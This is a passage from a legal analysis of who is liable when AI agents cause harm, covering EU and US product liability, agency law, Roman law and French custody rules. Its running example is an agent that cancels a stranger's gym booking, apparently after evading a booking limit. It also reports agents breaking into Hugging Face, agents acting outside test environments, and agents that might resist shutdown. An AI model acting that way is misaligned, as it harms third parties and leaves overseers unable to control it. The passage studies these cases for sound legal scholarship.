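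The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Ordinary updates do not restart the period, but a substantial modification does. A developer that publishes a model's weights may lose the power to correct a fault much sooner. It can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone replace a copy already downloaded, so its responsibility for later safety fixes probably ends at offering them.

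Developers cannot use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. Standard terms that place the risk on the end user would therefore have no effect, at least for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

### Customers who change the system

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The modifier is not liable if the damage came from a part they did not modify.

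A company that retrains a general chatbot to recommend drug doses and sells the result to clinics probably meets both conditions. The answer is less clear for a company that only gives an agent new instructions, such as to pursue overdue invoices and never give up. Developers of general-purpose models expect customers to write their own instructions. If the developer foresaw this use in its risk assessment, the customer has not substantially modified the product, and the developer remains its only manufacturer.

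This gives developers an awkward incentive to describe a product's purpose narrowly. They keep responsibility for the many uses they foresee, but a narrow description makes it easier to argue that their customers have made a new product. Courts can limit this advantage because they judge the original product by its reasonably foreseeable use, regardless of the developer's stated purpose.

The user in the booking case would not be a manufacturer, because he did not supply the agent to others or, as far as anyone knows, use it commercially. He could be liable only under other law, such as negligence. If a defective agent injured a stranger, the user's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed, but the stranger's own carelessness could.

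### Proving a defect inside a model

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A person harmed by an AI system rarely has the records or expertise to do this. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

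- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use

A broader presumption applies when proof would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly for technical reasons. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Under the preamble, someone suing over an AI system need not explain how the system's characteristics make the proof difficult. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

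Insurers can use the same rules, because the directive lets a person who has taken over the victim's rights bring the claim. That should help the German motor insurers who could not get system data. It will help less if the data never existed, although the lack of legally required records is itself a reason to presume a defect.

### Whether a lost booking is damage

None of this would have helped the customer removed from the waiting list, even if it had happened in the EU under the new rules. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss. Losing a place in the queue for a fitness class is not an injury, and the place is unlikely to count as property.

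The best argument would be that the agent destroyed data, namely the customer's entry on the list. But the gym used that entry for its business, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the gym could restore the entry at no cost, there might be no material loss either. The gym and the booking-software company could not claim because only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive.

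| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Removes a customer from a gym's waiting list | No |
| Wipes family photographs that have no backup | Yes |
| Wipes a freelancer's files, which serve both work and private life | No, because any professional use excludes data |
| Ruins the freelancer's laptop, which also serves both | Yes, because the exclusion covers only property used exclusively for work |
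| Publishes somebody's private messages | Not by itself, though data-protection law may help |
| Causes medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

These limits exclude much of the harm that agents are likely to cause. The directive does not cover the loss when an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account or loses a company's order book. Other national law may still provide compensation, but the claimant loses the directive's presumptions and may have to prove carelessness.

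### American courts and AI as a product

In the United States, a plaintiff suing over an AI system under product liability law must first persuade a court that the system is a product. Courts have mostly treated software as a service (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). They also exclude ideas and words from what counts as a product. The Dispatch cites the video game *Mortal Kombat* and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which courts refused to treat as products because the claims arose from the ideas in the games. In later cases about the Lyft and Grindr apps, courts distinguished an app's design from its content.

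*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied that distinction to AI. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after turning 14 in April 2023, and later killed himself. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging among other things that the app's design was defective. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's argument that software is not a tangible good. A federal judge in Florida rejected that argument on 21 May 2025. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned those defects rather than the ideas expressed in the app.

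The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's model and helped to integrate it. The claim would have failed if she had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. This part of the ruling could help an AI developer that publishes its research, but not one that helps a particular customer build a product.

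*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judge ruled at a stage when the mother's allegations had to be assumed true, and the case settled before any court decided whether the app was defective. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) notes that courts had not yet adopted a general theory of when generative AI is defective.

The suits against OpenAI may produce one. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) be coordinated. National Law Review counts twelve cases, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen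 to 50 or more.

One of the coordinated cases concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI answered that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). That defence would be harder to make under the European directive, where children's foreseeable behaviour is part of the test for a defect.

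The federal suits against OpenAI have so far settled little about whether ChatGPT is a product. On 13 April 2026 a judge in San Francisco let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling was about whether to wait for a similar case in state court, and it did not decide the product question. In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one. *Garcia* also came from a federal trial court in Florida, but that ruling does not bind other trial judges.

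These cases are about what a chatbot told its user. A person harmed by an agent might satisfy the *Garcia* test more easily, because cancelling a stranger's booking is not an idea or an expression. But if the loss were purely financial, American product liability law generally would not cover it either.

The distinction between products and services also produces a perverse result for AI. A developer that rents out access to its model keeps far more control over it than one that hands over a copy, yet it has the better argument that it supplied only a service. The European rule avoids this because it applies regardless of how the customer gets the software.

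### Strict liability or negligence

Even if AI systems are products, American courts may not hold their makers strictly liable. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to do so if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. According to Axios, this is harder while the norms of reasonable AI safety are still forming.

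An activity's usefulness is a good reason not to class it as so dangerous that whoever carries it on must pay for every accident. Usefulness is a weaker reason to exempt a defective product from liability, since cars are useful and their makers can still be strictly liable for defects. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies and so has an interest in the question, argues that existing product liability and consumer-protection law can already address many of the harms AI causes.

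The choice between strict product liability and negligence may matter little for design defects. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the evidence for that is much the same as the evidence that a company was careless. Plaintiffs can also win in negligence without settling what a product is. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts how a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users. A verdict of that kind may be enough incentive for a developer to add an approval step to its agent.

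### Harmful behaviour without an identifiable defect

Strict product liability still requires a defect, but a language model may cause harm without an identifiable one. Suppose an agent completes a million bookings properly, then removes a stranger's booking while making the next. Engineers may be unable to identify which part of the model caused the error or to reproduce it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses the difficulty of applying defect tests when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did.

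The law professor Anat Lior thinks courts can often infer fault from the event itself, without an explanation of what went wrong, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. This works where everyone knows how the system should behave. It would work for an agent that wipes a hard disk for no reason, but less well for a trading agent that loses money on a reasonable bet, or a negotiating agent that drives a supplier out of business with lawful offers.

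The European preamble goes further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Read broadly, this would cover almost everything a language model does wrong. But a preamble only guides the interpretation of the articles, which still impose liability only when a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court would have to decide how many errors people should expect from an agent, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human assistant or with rival agents. The directive offers little guidance on this beyond the rule that a better product does not by itself make an older one defective.

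The booking agent might be defective even though it did roughly what its user wanted. Under the directive, courts assess safety rather than fitness for use, and the public includes people who never agreed to deal with the agent. So a developer could not answer a bystander's claim by showing that its customer was satisfied.

### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current law is adequate. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent breaks in on its own initiative. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent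 could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable.

The administration's position has a serious weakness. Lawsuits can replace rules only if claimants have a realistic chance of winning, and OpenAI is still contesting whether its main service is a product. In October the White House's own Super Intelligence Force went beyond lawsuits, telling companies to report incidents and repair the harm.

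The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is one of several proposals in Congress that would change liability law. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products or services much as the European directive does, but claimants would still have to prove that something was wrong with the system or with the developer's conduct.

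Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on hacking. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard that resembles negligence. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would give even careful developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody yet considers standard.

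The SAFE AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It comes closest to the booking case because it bases liability on what the model did to a stranger. Much would depend on whose intention counts. If the man asked to be moved to the top of the list before the agent cancelled anything, Anthropic could argue that he intended the result, and he could reply that he never meant the agent to remove anybody.

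## Agency law: duties of the person an AI agent acts for

Agency law determines when one person is liable for what another does on their behalf. Suppose a landlord sends a rent collector to get the money, and the collector breaks down a tenant's door. Whether the landlord must pay for the door depends on whom the collector was working for and who had the right to give him orders. It does not depend on ownership, since the landlord does not own the collector. Agency law therefore seems well suited to an AI agent, which takes orders from somebody even when nobody can say who owns it.

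### Consent, benefit and control

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is a companion to the Restatement of Torts, which supplied the American rules on animals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sets out the three parts of the Agency Restatement's definition of an agency relationship. The principal and the agent must both agree to the relationship, though their conduct can show this without a written contract. The agent must act on the principal's behalf. The agent must also be subject to the principal's control, meaning that the principal can give instructions during the work, even if they never do.

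The principal has a right to this control but does not break agency law merely by failing to use it. Most of the duties fall on the legal agent, who must obey lawful instructions, put the principal's interests first, take reasonable care, and pass on facts the principal would want to know.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, including acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Instructions are rarely complete, so the agent must interpret them sensibly and sometimes ask the principal what they mean. *Apparent authority* depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of something the principal said or did. For example, a shop that puts someone behind the till cannot later tell customers that they had no permission to sell.

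A principal may have to pay for an agent's wrong if the principal authorised it or approved it afterwards (*ratification*). Employers are also vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the *scope of employment*, which is wider than the employee's authority. It covers an employee who does the assigned work in a forbidden way, such as a delivery driver who speeds against orders, but not one who takes the van to rob a shop for his own benefit. The rule generally does not apply to independent contractors, because the customer does not control how they work.

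Principals can also be liable for their own carelessness "in selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". A landlord who hires a collector with a known history of violence, or who ignores tenants' complaints about him, is personally at fault. This rule is the closest the Restatement comes to a duty to control the agent, but it creates liability only after someone has suffered foreseeable harm.

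The principal can normally end the relationship at any time by withdrawing the agent's authority. Apparent authority may last longer, because customers who don't know about the withdrawal can still rely on it. Similarly, if a user tells an AI agent to stop but leaves it logged in to a shop, the shop could still treat the agent's orders as the user's.

### A program as an instrument

Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The comment treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that an AI agent cannot give the consent that an agency relationship requires.

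Treating the program as an instrument works well when a person chose the harmful act. Someone who orders software to send a libellous letter has sent it, just as if they had used a typewriter. If nobody chose what the software did, the claimant usually has to rely on negligence or product liability instead.

Contract law has not needed to treat programs as agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. The person who used the system is bound by the contract.

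The Restatement's position may change. Kolt points out that the comment begins its description of programs with "At present" and cites one article in support but omits earlier opposing scholarship. That article described a programmed machine that "simply responds to its internal programming and external parameters". Kolt considers such descriptions outdated for agents that can plan and deceive the people they work for.

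### The dispute over the analogy

The best argument for applying agency rules anyway is that nobody should be able to reduce their legal responsibility by replacing a person with a machine. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, observes that a company is liable for falsehoods its human writers publish and bound by contracts its human agents sign. If using AI removed these obligations, companies would have a reason to use it even where it did the job worse. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, make the same point about the duty of care.

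Lior turns this into a proposal for strict liability under *respondeat superior*, the doctrine of an employer's vicarious liability. Lior describes an AI system as a "judgment-proof" agent, one from which nobody could collect damages, so the victim must be able to sue the human principal behind it. Lior borrows an image from Balkin, the clay golem of Jewish legend. The rabbi who uses the golem must pay for the damage it does. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the AI agent, while a stranger can do little to avoid it.

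Lior also argues that the comparisons with animals, products and slaves all reduce to agency, since each involves a human who controls the thing and is liable for it. If so, liability depends mostly on control, and calling the controller a principal adds little. The term also doesn't identify the right person. In the booking case, the user gave the agent its task, but Anthropic shaped its behaviour and ran the model. Lior accepts that the definition of the principal may vary and that there may be several principals.

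Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, and software cannot be one, so a court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. This test is workable for a cancelled booking but harder to apply to a program that makes ten thousand small decisions a second.

Critics of the analogy think such repairs add confusion. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms, partly because its rules on the agent's own liability have no use when the agent is not a person. Matthew Oliver, another critic whom Kolt discusses, worries that an operator could reduce its liability by leaving an AI agent unsupervised, because principals are less likely to be liable for agents they control less. This would work against any attempt to use agency law to support a duty of control. It is a good reason not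 to apply the distinction between employees and contractors to AI, but Lior's version of the analogy largely avoids the problem by making the principal strictly liable.

Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most troublesome, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. He is right about contracts and many contractors, but he understates employers' liability, because the scope of employment includes some acts that the employer prohibited. Scherer, who compared risky AI systems with wild animals, argues the opposite here, that agency law takes into account that agents use discretion, act unexpectedly and occasionally do the reverse of what they were told.

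Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose article features in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that lawyers should look instead at the technical systems connecting AI agents to their developers. They argue that these systems already restrain AI agents, arguably more firmly than law restrains human agents. They would have developers use the legal idea of loyalty as a design guide and build agents that explain their plans before acting. The booking agent had no such restraint, so the argument depends on developers building one.

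### Three rulings on companies' AI

Courts have so far held companies responsible for AI without deciding that the software was anybody's agent.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. The airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

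The tribunal summarized Air Canada's position as an argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called that position remarkable. Schneier attributes the argument to the airline, but the phrase is the tribunal's. Air Canada said it would comply with the decision. The decision is persuasive but does not bind courts, since the tribunal handles small claims.

In June 2026, a German court ruled on the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier wrote that month that the ruling might not stand. The stakes are high because Google produces so many summaries. Tests found mistakes in about a tenth of them, which Schneier calculates as some 16,000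 errors a second.

*Mobley v. Workday* uses agency law, though the alleged agent is a company. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that more than a hundred employers using it had rejected him, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. American discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the claim that Workday was the employers' agent to proceed, because they had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting candidates.

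The judge distinguished this from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria. Workday's use of AI to do the work made no difference, since otherwise employers could escape discrimination law by automating their decisions. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

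*Mobley* suggests a way around the Restatement's objection to treating programs as agents. A software company is a legal person and can consent to act for somebody. If it takes over a task that its customer would otherwise perform, the company can be the legal agent and the program its instrument. This reasoning fits a company that sells hiring decisions better than one like Anthropic, which sells general access to a model and had not agreed to handle anyone's gym bookings.

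### The FTC chair and the tool

The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, took up the instrument view at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. In remarks quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he also resisted describing agents as things that "break loose". He said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions.

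The remark covers a tool that does what someone told it to do. It does not address a tool that does something else while carrying out the request, or specify who "someone" is. Hennis reports that Reuters took Ferguson to mean developers, but notes that the reasoning applies to anyone who gives the instruction, including a business that uses the agent. In the booking case, that would be the user, even though Anthropic had also given the model standing instructions through training.

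Ferguson has not always favoured pursuing developers. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the commission acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and objected to penalising a company for what its customers might do. The two positions are consistent if the developer itself gave the instruction that led to the harm, as OpenAI did when its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during badly contained hacking work.

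*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the commission would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the inquiry reportedly covers agents that operated outside their test environments, and reads Ferguson's comment on audit trails as creating a "de facto federal standard" for keeping detailed logs. That overstates the effect of conference remarks, which are not binding, although a company under investigation would certainly be better off with the logs.

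### Developers as shadow principals

An AI agent usually follows instructions from others as well as its user. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent configured to favour shops that pay its developer a share of their revenue. The customer never sees this instruction. A human agent who took money from the other side would plainly breach the duty of loyalty. The AI agent owes no such duty in law, and the developer is neither the customer's agent nor openly a principal.

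Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Lee argues that they have a persistent but hidden influence over the agent, and that existing agency law has no category for them. Courts therefore lack a clear basis for imposing duties that would protect users and third parties. Lee proposes adapting the duties of loyalty and similar obligations to account for developers.

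This describes the booking case better than the idea of one principal and one agent does. Anthropic's training influenced how the agent reacted to an obstacle, and continued to influence it at every step. But a duty of loyalty would mainly protect the user, and the agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list was, if anything, too loyal to its user. Kolt sees the same danger in what AI researchers call alignment with a single person, and argues that agents should also respect the interests of people outside the relationship. A duty on the developer to prevent foreseeable harm would help the stranger more than a duty to serve the customer faithfully.

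### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents, without claiming that it applies to them directly. Kolt asks whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on AI agents, and finds problems with each.

Employers motivate people with pay and promotion, but an AI agent has no inherent interest in money. A developer could try to give it one, but Kolt, citing Oliver, argues that an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which rewards can't fix. This applies more to the early agents Kolt describes than to the one in the booking case, which was competent enough to find a flaw in the gym's software.

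Monitoring fails because close checking defeats the purpose of delegating. Kolt quotes the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "tautological challenge" of having humans watch systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the watching, but they may have the same faults. But an AI agent, unlike an employee, can record everything it does. Developers can often also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, though this may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

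As a last resort, a principal can dismiss, sue or disgrace a human agent. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and impossible if the agent can resist. Fines and prison do not deter it. Designing an AI agent to value its freedom so that punishment would work would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

Delegation complicates these duties. Under the Restatement, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. AI agents can start further agents in seconds. Gabison and Xian suggest that a person who carelessly chooses the first AI agent could be liable for negligent selection, and that the AI agent's choice of further agents would fall under negligent supervision. The user would then be responsible for agents he may not know exist.

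Kolt concludes that liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. That test can make a developer, a deployer or a user liable, and it does not require a principal.

### Property that acted for its owner

Roman law treated enslaved people as property that owners could buy, sell, lease and beat, and for much of Roman history kill. Enslaved people also ran shops, commanded ships and made contracts for their owners, so jurists developed detailed rules about what an owner owed when an enslaved person caused a loss. Writers on AI have borrowed from these rules. The comparison concerns only the owner's liability and does not excuse slavery.

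| What the enslaved person did | What the owner owed |
|---|---|
| Committed a wrong, such as theft or damage, without the owner's knowledge | Damages, or surrender of the person to the victim |
| Committed a wrong that the owner knew about and could have stopped | Damages in full |
| Made a contract while managing a fund the owner had set aside | Payment up to the value of the fund, plus any benefit the owner had received |
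| Made a contract on the owner's orders, or as the owner's appointed manager | Payment in full, within the order or appointment |

Lawyers call the first rule *noxal liability*. When an enslaved person was sold, liability for that person's earlier wrongs passed from the seller to the buyer. An owner could limit his loss to the person's market value by surrendering them. Nothing similar would work for AI. An owner who surrendered one copy of a model could run another, and the user in the booking case did not own Claude, so he could not surrender it.

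The second rule is more useful. The jurist Ulpian explained that an owner "knew" in the relevant sense if he could have prevented the wrong and did not. This links full liability to both knowledge and power, which is more precise than the "proper oversight" in Ohio's bill. Roman owners got that power from threats and violence against people who could suffer, while AI developers and users have to get it from design and access controls.

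In Roman law, the *peculium* was money or goods that an enslaved person managed but the owner legally held. Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* (2013) proposes a digital version. A fund would back an AI system that trades or makes contracts, so its trading partners would know what they could claim and its owner would know the most he could lose. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of a related idea, limited liability for makers, owners and users who pay into a compensation fund, but the idea did not become law.

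Applying such a cap to accidents would go further than Roman law, in which the *peculium* limited liability for contracts. A merchant could ask about the fund before agreeing to a deal, but the customer on the gym's waiting list had no such chance.

A liability cap also weakens the owner's reason to supervise. If an agent could cause $1 million of damage and its fund holds $10,000, the owner has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000 on preventing it. A regulator could require a larger fund for riskier agents, or lift the cap whenever the owner knew of the danger and could have acted, as the Romans did for wrongs. But if the cap depends on what the owner knew, he could keep its protection by never reading the logs, and the known-danger rule for animals has the same weakness.

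### The task authorised, the method not

Suppose the man in Melbourne had asked a human employee to get him a place in a class, and the employee had cancelled a stranger's booking to do it. The employee would probably have had no actual authority to cancel the booking. Even if the man had already asked whether he could move to the top of the list, a sensible employee would have answered the question and waited for instructions.

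The cancellation would still fall within the scope of employment under the Restatement, because the assistant was doing the assigned work and serving the employer's purpose. If the cancellation was a legal wrong, the employer would be liable for it. The employer would not have ratified it, since he ordered the assistant to undo it as soon as he heard about it.

This route is probably unavailable for an AI agent. An Australian court would not be bound by the Restatement, and in *Bird v DP* (2024), which concerned a priest who was not an employee, the High Court of Australia refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employment. The court is therefore unlikely to extend it to software.

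That leaves the stranger with a claim that the man was negligent in choosing or supervising the agent. The man could argue that nobody in his position would have foreseen the cancellation, unless he already knew that the agent had got round the limit on advance bookings. Kolt doubts whether foreseeability is the right test for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Keeping the test leaves the first victims of each new kind of misbehaviour without compensation, but dropping it makes users pay for harm caused by tendencies that only the developer could have tested for.

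Better evidence of what the user authorised would help establish whether an agent exceeded its authority. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which The Regulatory Review describes, would require consumer AI agents to work under documented permission of limited scope, which the user can withdraw, and to keep records of their actions. Documented permission to book only available places would have settled whether the agent was allowed to cancel somebody else's booking, but it would have prevented the cancellation only if the software enforced the limit.

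## Rules that follow control instead of title

Agency law can make someone responsible for an AI agent regardless of who owns it, but a court would first have to treat the program as that person's agent. French courts hold whoever has custody of a thing liable for the harm it causes, so they do not need to decide who owns it or whether it is someone's agent. EU and California lawmakers have also written AI rules that do not depend on ownership, though they disagree about what to use instead.

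### Custody in French law

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody (*garde*). The custodian, or *gardien*, is the French counterpart of a keeper. Wagner (2012), in *Custodian's Liability*, explains that the drafters meant this wording only as an introduction to the rules on animals and buildings. Judges later turned it into a rule of its own. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, used it against an employer after a towboat's boiler exploded and killed a worker, although nobody could show that the employer was at fault. An employer could still escape liability by disproving fault until 1930, when the court removed that defence in a case about a pedestrian hit by a lorry.

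The resulting rule makes custodians liable however careful they were, even if the thing was neither dangerous nor defective. Under the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a custodian escapes liability only by proving that an external cause made the damage impossible to avoid. An AI agent's unexpected decision would probably not count as an external cause, because it comes from the thing itself.

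The leading case on who counts as the custodian dates from 1941. Somebody stole a car belonging to a Dr Franck and ran a man over. The court held that Franck was not liable, because the theft had made it impossible for him to supervise the car. Since then the custodian has been the person with the "use, direction and control" of the thing. La Médiation de l'Assurance (2025), the French insurance ombudsman, defines each part:

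- *Use* means making use of the thing and profiting from it.
- *Control* means being able to supervise and master it, including its complex functions.
- *Direction* means using it independently, with the power of initiative over how it behaves.

The user in the booking case clearly had the use of his agent. He had only partial control, since he could stop the agent but not control the model behind it. Direction is the hardest part to apply. He set the task, but the agent decided how to carry it out, and the agent cannot be its own custodian. A French court would have to decide whether setting the task is enough to count as direction. Technical incompetence does not excuse a custodian, so the user could not rely on his failure to understand the technology.

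French courts quote the test but don't always follow it. Denizot (2026), in *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas*, points out that they presume the owner is the custodian and rarely accept that custody has passed to someone else. In one case, an eleven-year-old boy whose mother was visiting friends found a pellet gun in their basement and injured himself with it. The gun's owner was upstairs and didn't know what the boy was doing. French law allows even very young children to be custodians, yet the court held that custody had stayed with the owner. In another case, a man bought a ladder for a woman, took it to her house and fell off it while hanging curtains. The court treated her as the custodian, although she had never touched the ladder.

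Denizot concludes that liability in France usually goes with ownership, whatever reasons the courts give. The examples support this, but Denizot is arguing for that reading, and custody does sometimes pass from the owner to someone else, for instance under a lease or to a professional who takes charge of the thing. The examples still complicate the use of French law as proof that courts can manage without title.

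### Custody of structure and custody of behaviour

A person can hold a thing without being able to know what is wrong inside it. *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law* (Vergès, 2014) describes a 1956 case in which a cylinder of liquid oxygen exploded while a carrier was unloading it, and the expert witness could not establish why. By Vergès' account, the court treated the manufacturer as the custodian because it had kept supervision and control of these unusual containers even while the carrier was handling them.

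Legal scholars explain such results by dividing custody in two. The custodian of a thing's *structure* is liable for damage caused by its internal make-up, and the custodian of its *behaviour* is liable for damage caused by how somebody uses it. In a 1965 case, a customer left his car keys with a parking garage, and an attendant drove the car into another one. The customer was not liable, because he had handed over the use, direction and control of the car. The commentator Paul Esmein agreed, but added that the garage would not have been liable if a defect in the car had caused the damage. In a 1971 case, a bottle of lemonade exploded in a child's hands. The court held the drinks company liable because it had filled the bottle with fizzy liquid and no later owner could have tested the bottle.

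The lemonade company no longer owned the bottle, but Louisiana, whose civil code derives partly from the French one, used the same idea to keep an owner liable. In *Ross v. La Coste De Monterville* (1987), a case before the Supreme Court of Louisiana, the owners of an apartment building had lent a ladder to a new tenant's father, and it collapsed under him because a rivet had worn through the aluminium. The court held that owners who lend a thing keep custody of its structure and are liable for defects that arose before they lent it, even if they did not know about them. Louisiana's legislature largely reversed this in 1996 by making custodians liable only if they knew, or should have known, of the defect.

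Editions ENI's *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter in a French guide for practitioners, suggests applying the division to AI, with the designer as custodian of a system's structure and the user as custodian of its behaviour. For an agent like the one in the booking case, the structure would be mainly Claude's weights, and the behaviour would depend on the user's instructions and the access he gave it. The division works for simple failures but not for the most important ones.

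| What goes wrong | Structure or behaviour? |
|---|---|
| The user orders the agent to send abusive messages to the gym | Behaviour, because the user chose the act |
| A corrupted copy of the weights makes the agent book the wrong dates | Structure, because no user could have noticed the fault |
| The agent removes another customer to get its user a place | Both: training produced the tendency, and the task and access brought it out |
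| The agent records that its user dislikes questions, and stops asking before it acts | Both: the user's conduct has changed how the agent works |

The division suits a bottle because the strength of the glass does not depend on how somebody pours the lemonade. A model's weights cannot be separated from its behaviour in this way. Developers train a model to shape its behaviour, so its internal structure is largely a set of tendencies to act in certain ways. A user could therefore blame almost any failure on the model's structure, while a developer could blame the same failure on a badly chosen task.

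An expert might be able to find out by giving a different model the same task and access, and then giving the original model a narrower task. The fault seems to lie in the structure if the other model doesn't cancel anybody's booking, and in the behaviour if the narrower task prevents the cancellation. But both changes may well prevent it, and the expert would then have shown only that the developer and the user could each have avoided the harm.

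The French scholar André Tunc proposed a better answer in 1960, which the Louisiana court quotes. The victim could claim the whole loss from either custodian, and the one who paid could recover from the other by showing that the accident was due solely to a defect or solely to how somebody used the thing. The customer who lost a place in the fitness class would not need to know anything about how the AI was trained. The developer and the user would argue about the cause between themselves, though a private user would be at a serious disadvantage.

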